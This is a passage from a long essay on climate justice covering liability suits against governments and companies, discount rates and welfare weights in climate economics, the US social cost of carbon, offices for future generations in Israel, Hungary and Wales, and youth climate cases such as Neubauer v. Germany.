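According to National Indigenous Times' *Elders continue legal battle to protect island homes*, the two men argue on appeal that the government does owe them a duty of care, that Australia's excess emissions are a legal cause of the harm, and that courts can compensate cultural loss. The appeal judges heard the case from 28 to 31 July. Amnesty International Australia's *Thank you for standing with Uncle Pabai and Uncle Paul* confirms that the hearings took place, and in early August 2026 the islanders were waiting for a decision.

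The Swiss case resembles Lliuya's, but the four claimants ask for more. They live on Pari, a low Indonesian island that the sea floods repeatedly, and in January 2023 they sued Holcim, one of the world's largest cement makers. According to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Four Islanders of Pari v Holcim*, they want Holcim to pay a proportional share of their losses, contribute to flood protection, and cut its emissions from 2019 levels by 43% by 2030 and 69% by 2040.

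Their claim is based on the protection of personality in Swiss law, which covers a person's health and livelihood as well as property. This may suit them better than the German rule suited Lliuya, because their homes have already flooded and they don't have to predict a rare flood.

On 17 December 2025 the cantonal court in Zug agreed to hear the case. Bär & Karrer's *When Global Emissions Reach the Court Room* (2026) stresses that the court decided nothing else. Under a Swiss rule, judges at this stage largely assume that the alleged facts are true if those facts also matter for the final verdict, so their remarks about the islanders' rights are weaker evidence than they look. Holcim said it would appeal, and the court can consider the merits only if the ruling stands, according to Schellenberg Wittmer's *Climate case Asmania et al v Holcim* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *Climate Lawsuit Before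 Swiss Court Clears First Hurdle* (2026) still described the case as pending in March 2026.

### Tracing damage to one company

In both company cases, the claimants multiplied a company's share of emissions by a local cost. Callahan and Mankin's *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, published in *Nature* in April 2025, instead estimated how much the world economy had lost because a particular company's emissions made hot days hotter.

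They used the same method as for countries, with two changes. They replaced national emissions with a database of emissions linked to 111 large producers of fossil fuels and cement, which counts carbon dioxide from customers burning the fuel as well as from the companies' own operations. They also estimated lost income from the five hottest days of the year in each region rather than from the yearly average temperature.

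They concluded that the 111 companies' emissions had cost the world about $28 trillion in heat-related losses between 1991 and 2020. For Chevron, the largest investor-owned emitter, the likely range was $791 billion to $3.6 trillion. The losses were worst in hot, poor regions that had done little to cause them.

The upper figure for Chevron is more than four times the lower one. That range covers uncertainty within the method but not the possibility that the link between heat and growth is wrong in a more basic way.

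A more basic objection is that if Chevron had never pumped any oil, its rivals would have sold some of the missing fuel, so warming would have fallen by less than the model assumes. The calculation is therefore better understood as an estimate of Chevron's contribution than of how much better off we would be without the company. A court that divides responsibility for damage according to each party's contribution, as the Hamm judges were prepared to do, can use such a figure, but a court that asks what would have happened without the company also needs a model of the oil market.

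Several parties could also be held responsible for the same emissions. A driver burned the petrol, a government licensed the well and taxed the fuel, and Chevron sold it. Assigning all of the damage to the seller is a choice about responsibility that climate science can't justify. Oil companies add that the estimate leaves out how their products made people richer. I think this is the weakest of the objections in court, because a factory that floods a farm usually still has to pay for the damage, even if its products benefited its customers.

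The bigger problem for the claimants described here is that the study covers only heat, not glacial lakes or rising seas. A judge also cannot work out what one family lost from a regional loss of income. Lliuya needed better evidence about his lake, and his case did not fail over the link between warming and RWE.

### Recognition, orders and money

A claimant can win three things in court: a statement that the law protects them, an order that makes the defendant act, and a payment. The United States won all three in the Trail smelter dispute. The arbitrators held Canada responsible, limited the smelter's smoke and awarded the United States $78,000. But both governments had agreed to the arbitration, only one smelter was to blame, and the farmers harmed by the smoke had a powerful state on their side.

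Vanuatu and Lliuya both won recognition, Vanuatu on a much larger scale through the opinion it obtained. Recognition can help later claimants, who may be able to build on it. But by itself it does not protect Lliuya's house from the lake above it.

A court order to act can do more for the poor than a payment, even if they had no part in the case. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the campaign group Urgenda, that the government cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The government closed a coal plant early and narrowly met the target, partly because of the pandemic. Lower Dutch emissions also mean less warming for people in Vanuatu. But they benefited because the Dutch claimants had their own stake in the cuts, acting for people living in the Netherlands, and could hold their government to account in its own courts.

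Money is the hardest remedy to obtain, and suing a company in its home country is probably the most promising route. German courts can seize RWE's assets if it refuses to pay, so a Peruvian farmer who won there could rely on the German state to enforce the judgment. He could do so only as long as Germany's parliament, which answers to German voters and employers, left the law as it is. The sums per defendant are also small. At a share of 0.38% each, Lliuya would have needed to win against about 260 companies of RWE's size to pay for all of the works.

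## How economic calculations count poor and future people

Most decisions about emissions never reach a court. Officials decide whether a rule on cars or power stations is worth its cost, and many use cost-benefit analysis. They add up the rule's costs and savings in money, and favour it if the savings are larger. Climate victims in other countries and in the future take no part in this, but officials can't finish the calculation without deciding how much those people count.

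Suppose a rule costs a rich family $100 and saves a poor family $90. The total is a net loss of $10, so the rule fails. This calculation makes an ethical assumption that officials may not notice, which is that a dollar matters equally to both families. For a family living on $3 a day, $90 is a month's income. If a dollar does ten times as much good for the poor family, then counting dollars equally means counting the poor family's welfare at a tenth of the rich family's. That tenth is an unstated welfare weight, as in the model in the first section. The same problem arises when officials add up dollars from different years, and economists have argued about that case far more.

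### The Ramsey rule

The usual formula for the discount rate is based on reasoning that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, published in 1928. It assumes that an extra dollar does less good the more a person already consumes. If someone consumes $c$, the welfare from one more dollar is $c^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ (eta) sets how quickly that welfare falls as consumption rises. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if $\eta$ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if $\eta$ is 2.

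Now suppose people give up one dollar today so that others can have $1+r$ dollars next year. Consumption grows at a rate $g$, so each of next year's dollars does less good, by a factor of $(1+g)^{-\eta}$. The decision-maker may also give next year's welfare less weight simply because it comes later, by a factor of $1/(1+\delta)$. The exchange breaks even when

$$1 = (1+r)\,\frac{(1+g)^{-\eta}}{1+\delta},$$

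and for small percentages this is very nearly

$$r = \delta + \eta g.$$

The first term, $\delta$ (delta), is *pure time preference*, the yearly discount on welfare itself, and it is the only term that makes people count for less because they live later. The second, $\eta g$, is the wealth effect. It makes future people's dollars count for less because they will probably be richer. By the same reasoning, a rich person's dollar would count for less than a poor person's today. If future people were going to be poorer, $g$ would be negative and the wealth effect would make damage to them count for more.

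### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the British government published a review of the economics of climate change by its chief economist, Nicholas Stern. It concluded that unchecked warming would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output a year, and perhaps 20% or more, and called for rapid cuts in emissions. The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied within weeks in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), arguing that these conclusions depended on a rate of pure time preference close to zero, which gives the welfare of future people almost the same weight as that of people alive today.

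The table compares Stern's values with those that Nordhaus used soon afterwards. The last two rows change one of Nordhaus's values at a time.

| | $\delta$ | $\eta$ | $g$ | Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |
| Nordhaus with Stern's $\delta$ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18 billion |
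| Nordhaus with Stern's $\eta$ | 1.5% | 1 | 2% | 3.5% | $32 billion |

A government that used Stern's rate would spend up to 53 times as much to prevent the same damage as one that used Nordhaus's. The gap is somewhat smaller if growth slows over the century. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives Nordhaus's long-term rate as 4.5%, which would make the damage worth about $12 billion today.

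The last two rows show that this dispute is at least as much about $\eta$ as about whether future people matter as much as we do. Nordhaus found the same in DICE, his model of the climate and the world economy. In the 2006 version, pure time preference started at 3% and fell slowly, and the best carbon price for 2005 was $17 per ton of carbon. When he set pure time preference to 0.1%, the price rose to $159. He then kept the 0.1% but raised $\eta$ from 1 to 2.25, so that the model again matched actual interest rates and savings, and the price fell to $20. Someone who gives every generation equal weight can therefore end up close to Nordhaus's original price if they expect future people to be much richer and think extra money matters much less to the rich.

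Nordhaus had a good reason for wanting the model to match market interest rates. If ordinary investments earn 5% a year and a climate project earns 2%, we could leave future people better off by making the ordinary investments and passing on the proceeds. This argument works only if somebody keeps the money invested for a century and then gives it to the people whom warming has harmed, and no institution does that. Market rates also reflect only the choices of living people with the means to save or borrow. Those choices show how much today's savers care about their own later years, which is weak evidence of what they owe to strangers in 2126.

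### Whether later welfare should count for less

The main argument for setting $\delta$ at zero is impartiality, since a child's death from malaria is as bad in 2126 as it is now. Ramsey and the economists Arthur Pigou and Roy Harrod held this view. Stern allowed 0.1% only because humanity might not survive to receive the benefits. Even that small rate implies about a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, and Nordhaus complained that the review hardly justified it.

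Another argument concerns a person who could live either in this century or in the next, and would be slightly better off in the next, with nobody else affected. A positive $\delta$ can make the later life count as the worse outcome, even though it is better for that person. Discounting can also lead planners to make choices they could foresee regretting. A planner in 2026 might choose a small benefit in 2050 over a larger one in 2100. If they discount the future but not the past, by 2100 they will consider the choice a mistake, even though they have learned nothing new.

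Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, object that Stern ignored *agent-relative ethics*, a tradition going back to David Hume in which what people ought to do depends partly on their relationships. Parents may put their own children before strangers, and on this view a generation may put itself and its children before people in the distant future. They think this is probably close to public attitudes around the world. The view is a reasonable account of what morality lets us keep for ourselves, but it gives less support to harming other people. Parents may pay for their own children's schooling rather than a stranger's, but they may not flood the stranger's house to raise the money.

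The objection that a zero rate would place too great a burden on people alive now is harder to answer. Kenneth Arrow, another Nobel laureate, calculated that under some plausible assumptions a zero rate would require them to save more than two-thirds of their income. Nordhaus estimated that Stern's values, applied to the whole economy, would almost double the world's net savings rate and cut current consumption by about 14%, or $6 trillion a year. The beneficiaries would be much richer than the people paying. Under Stern's own growth forecast, average consumption rises from $7,600 in 2006 to $94,000 in 2200, and severe climate damage lowers the 2200 figure only to $81,000.

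Nordhaus also imagined scientists discovering a flaw in the climate system that would reduce world output by 0.01% every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that, with Stern's values, people today should be willing to pay 15% of a year's world consumption to remove it. A simple calculation with a constant population gives about 8%, which is still absurdly high.

Raising $\eta$ removes much of the demand for saving without making later people's welfare count for less, so the objection is stronger against Stern's combination of values than against a zero $\delta$. The averages also don't show who will suffer the damage. The people who lose most from warming in 2100 may still be poor, and then the wealth effect gives the wrong answer for them. Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues tested this in *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* (2015) by adding rich and poor groups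 within each region of RICE, Nordhaus's model of separate world regions. Their results suggest that how damage is divided between these groups could affect the carbon price as much as the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus.

### What the specialists recommend

In 2014 Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 economists and other scholars who had published on discounting in leading journals, and 197 gave usable answers. The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, and 38% of the experts chose 0.1% or less. But the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1%, and one expert chose 8%. The researchers therefore rejected the IPCC's claim of a broad consensus for a rate at or near zero.

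The experts agreed more about the overall discount rate. Their recommendations ranged from 0 to 10%, but more than three-quarters would have accepted the median of 2%. At that rate, $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is worth $138 billion today, much closer to Stern's figure than to Nordhaus's.

Most of them did not derive their recommendations from the simple Ramsey rule. When the researchers put each expert's own values for $\delta$, $\eta$ and $g$ into it, the average result was 3.5%, against an average recommendation of 2.3%. One reason is that future growth is uncertain. If future people might be poor, it makes sense to set more aside for them, so a common extension of the rule lowers the rate by $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta(\eta+1)\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of growth. Other experts pointed out that unspoiled nature will become scarcer and so more valuable compared with manufactured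 goods.

Ethics also explains part of the disagreement. The researchers asked experts how much weight governments should give to justice towards future generations and how much to expected returns on investments. Experts who would consider only justice recommended a rate about two percentage points lower than those who would consider only returns. The researchers acknowledge that, because of the journals they chose, the agreement on 2% may leave out scholars from developing countries, where the damage is likely to be worst.

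### Negishi weights

*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) points out that research on carbon prices has focused far more on discounting than on comparing rich and poor people who live at the same time. The paper uses the RICE model to study how the weights given to different regions change the best price.

A model with several regions needs such weights to add up their welfare. If it counted everyone's welfare equally, it would immediately recommend moving money from the United States to Africa, because an extra dollar does more good there, and would continue until incomes were equal. To prevent this, many modellers use weights named after the Japanese economist Takashi Negishi. They multiply each region's welfare by

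$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{c_i^{-\eta}} = c_i^{\,\eta},$$

where $c_i$ is the region's consumption per person. An extra dollar in region $i$ then adds $\alpha_i \times c_i^{-\eta} = 1$ to the total, wherever the region is. Moving money between regions no longer improves anything, so the model leaves the existing distribution of income alone.

The drawback of Negishi weights is that rich people's welfare counts for more. If $\eta$ is 1 and Americans consume twenty times as much as people in a poor country, an American's welfare counts twenty times as much. Stanton's *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (2010) describes this as a key ethical assumption that most users of the models know nothing about. The weights also make climate finance pointless within the model, because a dollar that Germany sends to Nepal through the loss and damage fund raises weighted welfare in Nepal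 by as much as it lowers it in Germany.

The weights are also hard to reconcile with the wealth effect in the discount rate. Nordhaus's $\eta$ of 2 makes a dollar count for much less if it belongs to a rich person in 2126, but Negishi weights cancel that effect for a rich person alive today. The modeller therefore assumes that money matters less to richer people when this reduces what we owe to later generations, but not when it would increase what rich countries owe to poor ones.

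### Equity weights in a two-country example

The alternative is *equity weighting*, which gives more weight to a dollar of damage when it falls on poorer people. Suppose people in one country consume $50,000 a year and people in another consume $5,000, and one more ton of carbon dioxide does $10 of damage in the rich country and $30 in the poor one. If we measure damage in rich-country dollars, each dollar lost in the poor country counts as $(50{,}000/5{,}000)^\eta$ dollars.

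| How the rich country counts | Its own damage | The poor country's damage | Total per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic damage only | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Equal dollars, as with Negishi weights | $10 | $30 | $40 |
| Equity weights, $\eta = 1$ | $10 | $300 | $310 |
| Equity weights, $\eta = 2$ | $10 | $3,000 | $3,010 |

The physical damage is the same in every row. With $\eta$ at 1, the rich country should pay up to $310 to avoid emitting the ton, but the poor country should pay only up to $31, because losing $31 reduces its people's welfare as much as losing $310 reduces the welfare of people in the rich country. Under equity weights, rich countries should therefore make more expensive cuts than poor ones.

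Governments have occasionally used weights of this kind. In 2002 the British government adopted an official cost of carbon that included them.

### Whether climate policy should redistribute income

Defenders of Negishi weights point out that governments will not equalise incomes worldwide, so a model that assumes they will is of little use to anyone setting a carbon price. They also argue that cutting emissions is an inefficient way to help poor people. In the example with $\eta$ at 1, the rich country might spend $310 to avoid a ton that does $40 of damage. If it instead emitted the ton and gave the poor country $100, both countries would be better off, the poor country by $70 after its losses and the rich country by $200.

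The argument is sound if the rich country pays the $100, but the loss and damage fund had paid out nothing by November 2026. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on Stanton's work, adds that even if redistribution can't happen, a good policy gives equal weight to its effects on each person's welfare. The absence of transfers is a reason to stop the model from recommending them, not to give poor people's losses less weight when deciding how much to emit.

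The defence also assumes that modellers can separate climate change from inequality, although emissions make some people poorer. Whether cutting emissions is a gift to poor countries or only an end to harming them depends on what each side had a right to in the first place. Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026) show in *Coase Meets Negishi* that different property rights, from a right to pollute to a right to be free of pollution, justify different welfare weights. They also find that separating climate change from inequality does not produce a single efficient answer, because both climate change and climate policy have winners and losers. The duty the World Court places on states to prevent significant harm to other states seems closer to a right to be free of pollution, though the judges said nothing about welfare weights.

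Large equity weights conflict with how governments spend money. In the example, an $\eta$ of 2 counts a dollar lost in a poor country as a hundred dollars at home, and no government budgets that way. A government that used this weight only for carbon would have trouble explaining its small aid budget. But this is an argument for a more moderate weight or more aid, not for making rich people's welfare count for more.

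### The American social cost of carbon

The best-known official calculation is the American social cost of carbon, a dollar estimate of all the damage one more ton of carbon dioxide will do while it stays in the atmosphere. Its history shows how much the estimate depends on whom officials count. These values are for a ton emitted in 2020, in dollars from slightly different years.

| Administration | Value per ton | Whose damage | Main discount rate |
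|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 | about $42 | The world's | 3% |
| Trump, first term | about $1–7 | The United States' | 7% and 3% |
| Biden, interim value of 2021 | $51 | The world's | 3% |
| Biden, EPA value of 2023 | $190 | The world's | 2% |
| Trump, since May 2025 | No official value | – | – |

The first Trump administration lowered the social cost of carbon mainly by leaving out damage in other countries. In 2010 government economists had put the American share of the benefits from cutting emissions at 7–23%, so counting only that share removes most of the total. A 7% discount rate removed most of the rest. In an example from the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), damage of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $52,000 today at a 3% discount rate and only about $3,000 at 6%.

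The case for counting only domestic damage is that American agencies spend American money under American law, and voters can reasonably expect officials to put them first. But if every government did this, each would ignore most of the damage its emissions cause, and Americans would suffer from everyone else's emissions. Counting global damage may persuade other governments to do the same, which would benefit Americans. Some damage abroad also reaches the United States through trade and migration. Even a government that cared only about Americans might therefore choose a value well above the domestic one, though perhaps not the full global one.

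In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised the value to $190 by using newer estimates of damage and a lower discount rate. With a discount rate of 2.5% the value would have been $120, and with 1.5% it would have been $340. The EPA did not use equity weights. It valued deaths in proportion to the average income of the country where they happen, so a death in a country with a twentieth of the average American income counts for a twentieth as much as an American death.

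On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump signed an energy order that disbanded the group of agencies responsible for estimating the social cost of carbon. The EPA then announced that it was reconsidering the estimate. On 5 May, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025), issued by the White House's acting regulatory chief, repeated the order's claim that the calculation had "logical deficiencies" and "a poor basis in empirical science". Clark told agencies to stop putting a price on climate damage unless their governing laws plainly required it, according to *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025). Argus Media reported that he expected such cases to be "few to none", and that in those cases agencies should do the minimum and normally count only domestic effects.

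The journalist Lisa Friedman reported that Clark's main argument was uncertainty, including about whether human emissions were changing the climate at all. Doubt about whether they were contradicts the scientific evidence. The size of the damage is uncertain, and the EPA's own estimates range from $120 to $340. But an agency that leaves the damage out of its calculations in effect values it at zero, which is below all of these estimates. A federal appeals court had already ruled in 2007 that an agency could not treat the benefit of lower emissions as worthless just because its exact value was uncertain.

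On 12 February 2026 Trump also revoked the EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger human health, which had required the agency to regulate them. Tandon, Keating and colleagues expected several legal challenges in *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?* (2026). They also reported EPA head Lee Zeldin's claim that the repeal would save "trillions". If the repeal survives in court, the agency will have much less reason to calculate the damage emissions cause, since it will write fewer rules to limit them.

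### How far the numbers changed decisions

The dollar value placed on a ton of emissions can easily decide whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose a rule would cost $50 million and prevent a million tons of emissions, with no other benefits. It passes if each ton is valued at $190, because the benefits total $190 million, but it fails at $7 a ton, because they total only $7 million.

In practice, rules that cut carbon emissions usually have other benefits. A standard for more efficient refrigerators saves their owners money on electricity, and a limit on coal plants reduces soot, which kills people living nearby. These benefits often exceed a rule's cost even if the cut in carbon is valued at zero. The economists Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz examined major federal rules issued from 2008 onwards and found little evidence that the social cost of carbon had changed which policies agencies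 chose. Their 2015 study covers only the earlier, lower values. A value of $190 could have changed more decisions, but it was in use for little more than a year before Trump returned to office.

The number may have had some influence that such a comparison can't detect. Officials may propose a stricter rule if they expect it to pass more easily, and a published estimate helps an agency defend its rule in court. According to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*, the 2025 guidance criticizes regulators for often using the metric where no law explicitly required it, which at least shows that they found it useful.

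Policy also influenced the number. The official value fell when a president wanted fewer limits on emissions, rose when his successor wanted more, and disappeared when the first president returned to office. Improvements in the science and economics over those years explain part of the rise to $190, but they can't explain why the value fell and later disappeared.

Other governments still use such values. Canada adopted figures based on the EPA's new method in 2023, and regulators in Minnesota use the EPA's own figures when they compare ways of generating electricity. Some decisions about new power plants therefore still count damage in Bangladesh and in the next century, although the US federal government no longer requires its agencies to do so.

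## Offices, lawsuits and procedures that speak for future people

An economist can change how much future people count by changing one number in a formula, and the next government can change it back. Some democracies have tried to give future people more lasting protection by employing someone to argue for them. Young people have also gone to court over the climate they will live in, and researchers have run lab experiments to test which procedures lead a group to leave something for the next group.

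### Three offices

In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up a Commission for Future Generations at the urging of a single member from a small liberal party. Its only commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a former judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's law committee, according to the World Future Council (2016). He could demand documents from ministries, speak in committees and propose laws on almost anything except foreign and security policy. His strongest power was to delay bills, because a committee had to give him time to prepare an opinion and he decided how much he needed. Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*, call this equivalent to a suspensive veto that could do most damage to a budget bill with a deadline.

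Shoham rarely used this power openly, but he did threaten privately to use it in order to speed up a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools. With at most four staff, he launched 166 legislative initiatives. Of these, 93 succeeded, though nobody knows how many would have passed without him.

Hungary's parliament voted almost unanimously in 2007 for an ombudsman for future generations, after years of campaigning by an environmental group. To win the votes, supporters had narrowed the job from fairness between generations to the environment. Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, took office in May 2008. He investigated complaints from the public, could ask the Constitutional Court to review laws, and could suspend official decisions that harmed the environment until someone had checked their legality. In his first 18 months, his office handled 422 complaints and opened 271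 investigations. It stopped a change to a development plan in Budapest that would have paved over more land, and got a factory to install noise protection. Smith (2019), in *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations*, reports that Fülöp never suspended a decision, because his staff was too small to defend doing so and he thought an overseer who did would in effect be governing.

The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires Welsh public bodies, including government departments, to set long-term objectives and take reasonable steps to meet them. The Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies and checks their progress, but can't block their decisions. A body that rejects a recommendation must publish its reasons.

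The table's scores for each office's formal powers come from *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (Rose, 2024). Rose counted how many of 21 features each office had, such as a right to propose laws, access to a branch of government or a basis in the constitution.

| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| In operation | 2001–2006 | 2008–2011 | Since 2016 |
| Strongest power | Delaying bills | Suspending official decisions | Requiring a reasoned public reply |
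| Staff | Up to 4 | About 35 | 27 |
| Yearly budget | About €400,000 | Under €1 million | About £1.6 million, plus project money |
| Rose's score out of 21 | 15 | 19 | 12 |
| Fate | Post left empty, then abolished in 2010 | Downgraded to a deputy's post | Still operating |

### Why the power to obstruct is hard to keep

When Shoham's term ended in 2006, nobody appointed a successor, although the law required one. Knesset members later justified abolishing the post by saying that it cost too much and interfered in their work. The objection to cost is hard to take seriously, since the post cost €400,000 a year, but the objection to interference was sincere. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes a member who complained that an outsider was "depriving us of our role". Some religious politicians also thought Shoham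 had a secular idea of what future Israelis would want.

This is to be expected, because a parliament will keep such an office as long as the trouble it causes is smaller than the trouble of getting rid of it. Every power to delay or block increases the trouble the office causes, but the trouble of abolishing it depends entirely on protest from living people, since the future people it represents have no leverage. Lenders would demand higher interest at once if ministers abolished an independent central bank, but people born in 2080 can't penalize ministers for abolishing their commissioner. The office's leverage comes from the politicians it is supposed to restrain, and they can take it back, so giving it more power strengthens their motive to remove it without making it any better able to defend itself.

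Israel fits this explanation best. Shoham used his veto sparingly, partly because he knew a simple majority could change the law, but he lost his position anyway.

Hungary fits less well. Viktor Orbán's coalition won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and rewrote the constitution, removing many checks on its power. *The Role of the Ombudsman*, published by the present ombudsman's office (AJBH), describes how the reform merged the offices of three independent specialised commissioners into one and made the commissioners deputies. Even a much weaker office for future generations might have lost its independence in this reorganisation. But Fülöp had clashed with a wealthy supporter of the government, so ministers had a particular reason to want him under supervision. He resigned in September 2012. His successors can investigate only with the general ombudsman's agreement.

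The Welsh office's survival fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. The abolished offices that Rose studied all closed around the time of a change of government, whereas Labour, which created the Welsh office, led the Welsh government throughout the commissioner's first ten years.

Rose compared eight such offices, four of which governments had dismantled. Those four included the two most powerful, in Hungary and Israel, and two of the weakest, a French council whose president resigned over nuclear weapons tests and the UK's Sustainable Development Commission, which closed partly because of budget cuts. He concludes that offices of middling strength last best. With eight cases, this pattern is tentative. If strength made no difference, the two strongest offices would still both be among the four dismantled about one time in five.

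He also found evidence against the opposite worry, raised by some philosophers, that a short-sighted democracy would never create a strong office. Israel and Hungary created theirs when growth was slow and unemployment was high. Politicians apparently find it easier to vote for a future restraint than to accept it once it applies to them.

The politicians who objected had a selfish argument, but they also argued reasonably that nobody had elected Shoham and that future people could not correct him if he misjudged their needs. Nor is it obvious that one lawyer should be able to hold up a national budget on their behalf. Shoham answered that he tried only to keep the widest range of choices open for future people. Smith finds this answer too easy, since people disagree about which choices are worth keeping open and who should pay to do so. He instead defends the offices by pointing out that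 elected parliaments created them and could abolish them, so they were never above democracy. This defence works, but it means the offices will always be weak, because an office that is legitimate only as long as a majority can remove it can't protect anyone from a determined majority.

Smith's remedy is to give the office a constituency of living people through panels of randomly chosen citizens, who would study a long-term question and advise the commissioner. This would make the advice more representative and might make the office harder to abolish. The record so far is discouraging, because neither Fülöp's office nor the Israeli commission survived in its original form, even though his complaints system brought him into contact with hundreds of people and public support for the commission grew while it existed. Neither tried citizens' panels, though, so the proposal is still largely untested.

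### The M4 relief road

Supporters of the Welsh model often mention the M4 relief road, a 14-mile motorway the Welsh government wanted to build around Newport, partly across the protected wetlands of the Gwent Levels. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it. She accused ministers of misinterpreting their own Act, BBC News reported in *M4 plan could set dangerous precedent, says commissioner*. Rhodri Clark (2018) reported in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism* that the government replied in its closing submission to the public inquiry that her suggestions were "wholly unwarranted".

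On 4 June 2019 First Minister Mark Drakeford cancelled the road. Howe called it a "brave decision". She said the road had been a short-term solution from the 20th century and at odds with the Act (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019).

Howe's part in the outcome was probably modest. The inquiry inspector had backed the road despite her arguments. BBC News (2019) reported that the cabinet had already decided in April that it could not afford the £1.4 billion. It attributed the cancellation to a change of leader, since Drakeford had always been less keen on the road than his predecessor. Drakeford added that he would have refused it on environmental grounds even if the money had been available, and Howe had spent two years making that case in public. But he did not adopt her reading of the law. Later that month, according to *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations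 Act* (Clark, 2019), she was arranging a meeting with the government to discuss their "fundamental differences" over the Act.

The episode also shows an advantage of having no veto. Howe publicly attacked the government's largest transport project and kept her post, budget and powers. If she had been able to halt the road alone, the debate would have centred on her instead of the road.

The office's wider influence is of a similar kind. Between April 2024 and March 2025 it gave advice and support 540 times and examined 238 objectives from 33 public bodies. The Auditor General for Wales found that the Act was changing conversations and some long-term planning. But some bodies had given the Act little or no explicit thought, and he concluded that it "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended".

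### The UN declaration of 2024

Rose and Hoffmann report that the Welsh commissioner's team helped shape the UN's Declaration on Future Generations, which UN members adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In it, governments promise to consider long-term effects, for instance by making more use of forecasts and impact assessments. The declaration is not binding and does not create a court, fund or office with its own powers, though it notes a proposal by the Secretary-General to appoint a special envoy for future generations.

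The declaration's firmest follow-up provision is a General Assembly review of progress in the 2028–2029 session, so no government has to account for what it has done until then. The European Union has had a commissioner responsible for fairness between generations since late 2024. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced the post five days before the UN vote on the declaration. Some campaigners count the post as progress on the declaration, but the same campaigning may have encouraged both.

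### Germany's Neubauer ruling

Courts can do more than commissioners, because governments usually obey them. The most important case for future people so far is *Neubauer v. Germany*, in which the climate activist Luisa Neubauer and other young people challenged Germany's 2019 climate law. The law required a 55% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030 but set no adequate path after that. The Federal Constitutional Court decided the case on 24 March 2021.

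The claimants argued mainly that the state was failing to protect their lives and health. The judges rejected this argument because the government was taking some action on climate change and the constitution gives it wide discretion over how to act. They ruled against the law on grounds of freedom instead.

The German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, with responsibility towards future generations. The judges read this as a duty to eventually stop adding to global warming, in line with the Paris Agreement. Countries can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide before then. An official expert council had estimated Germany's share at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards, for a two-in-three chance of holding warming to 1.75°C. The law allowed Germany to emit nearly all of this by 2030, leaving less than a billion tonnes, or about two years' emissions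 at the rate permitted for 2030.

Almost everything people do, from driving to heating a home to running a business, still causes some emissions. Germany may emit only a limited total, so whatever it emits before 2031 reduces what is left for everyone afterwards. If it emits a lot before then, the constitution would require a later government to restrict ordinary life abruptly and severely. The judges concluded that the 2019 law already interfered with the freedom that the claimants would have in the 2030s, so parliament had to spread the burden more fairly over time.

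Because the estimate of 6.7 billion tonnes was uncertain, the judges did not strike down the 2030 target. They ordered parliament only to set out the path after 2030 in more detail, and gave it until the end of 2022.

Within months, parliament did more than the ruling required. The new law raised the target for 2030 from 55% to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040, and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The ruling can't fully explain this, since it did not demand a higher target for 2030. Germany had an election in September 2021, and the Greens were leading some polls that spring, so the governing parties had their own reasons to look decisive, and the ruling gave them an opportunity to act.

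In 2024 a different coalition loosened the law but kept its headline targets. The old version set a yearly emissions limit for each sector, and a ministry whose sector exceeded its limit had to propose emergency measures. Transport repeatedly exceeded its limit. Under the reform, the government looks at total projected emissions across all sectors up to 2030, and must act only if the projections show an overshoot two years in a row.

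The government defended the change as more efficient, which has some merit because a tonne of emissions from a power station warms the planet as much as a tonne from a car. But the reform also removed the nearest deadline any minister faced. The transport minister had been required to act within months, whereas a target for 2045 mostly binds politicians who are not yet in office. Environmental groups have challenged the reform in the same court.

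Some claimants in *Neubauer* lived in Bangladesh and Nepal. The judges agreed to consider their complaints but found no breach of their rights. The argument about freedom did not apply to them, because rapid emissions cuts by the German government would restrict people living in Germany, not those in Bangladesh or Nepal.

### Two American cases

The plaintiffs in *Juliana v. United States* sought much more than those in *Neubauer* and won nothing. In 2015 twenty-one people aged 8 to 19 sued the federal government in Oregon. They claimed a constitutional right to a stable climate and asked the court to order a national plan for phasing out fossil fuel emissions. The climate scientist James Hansen joined the suit as guardian for future generations.

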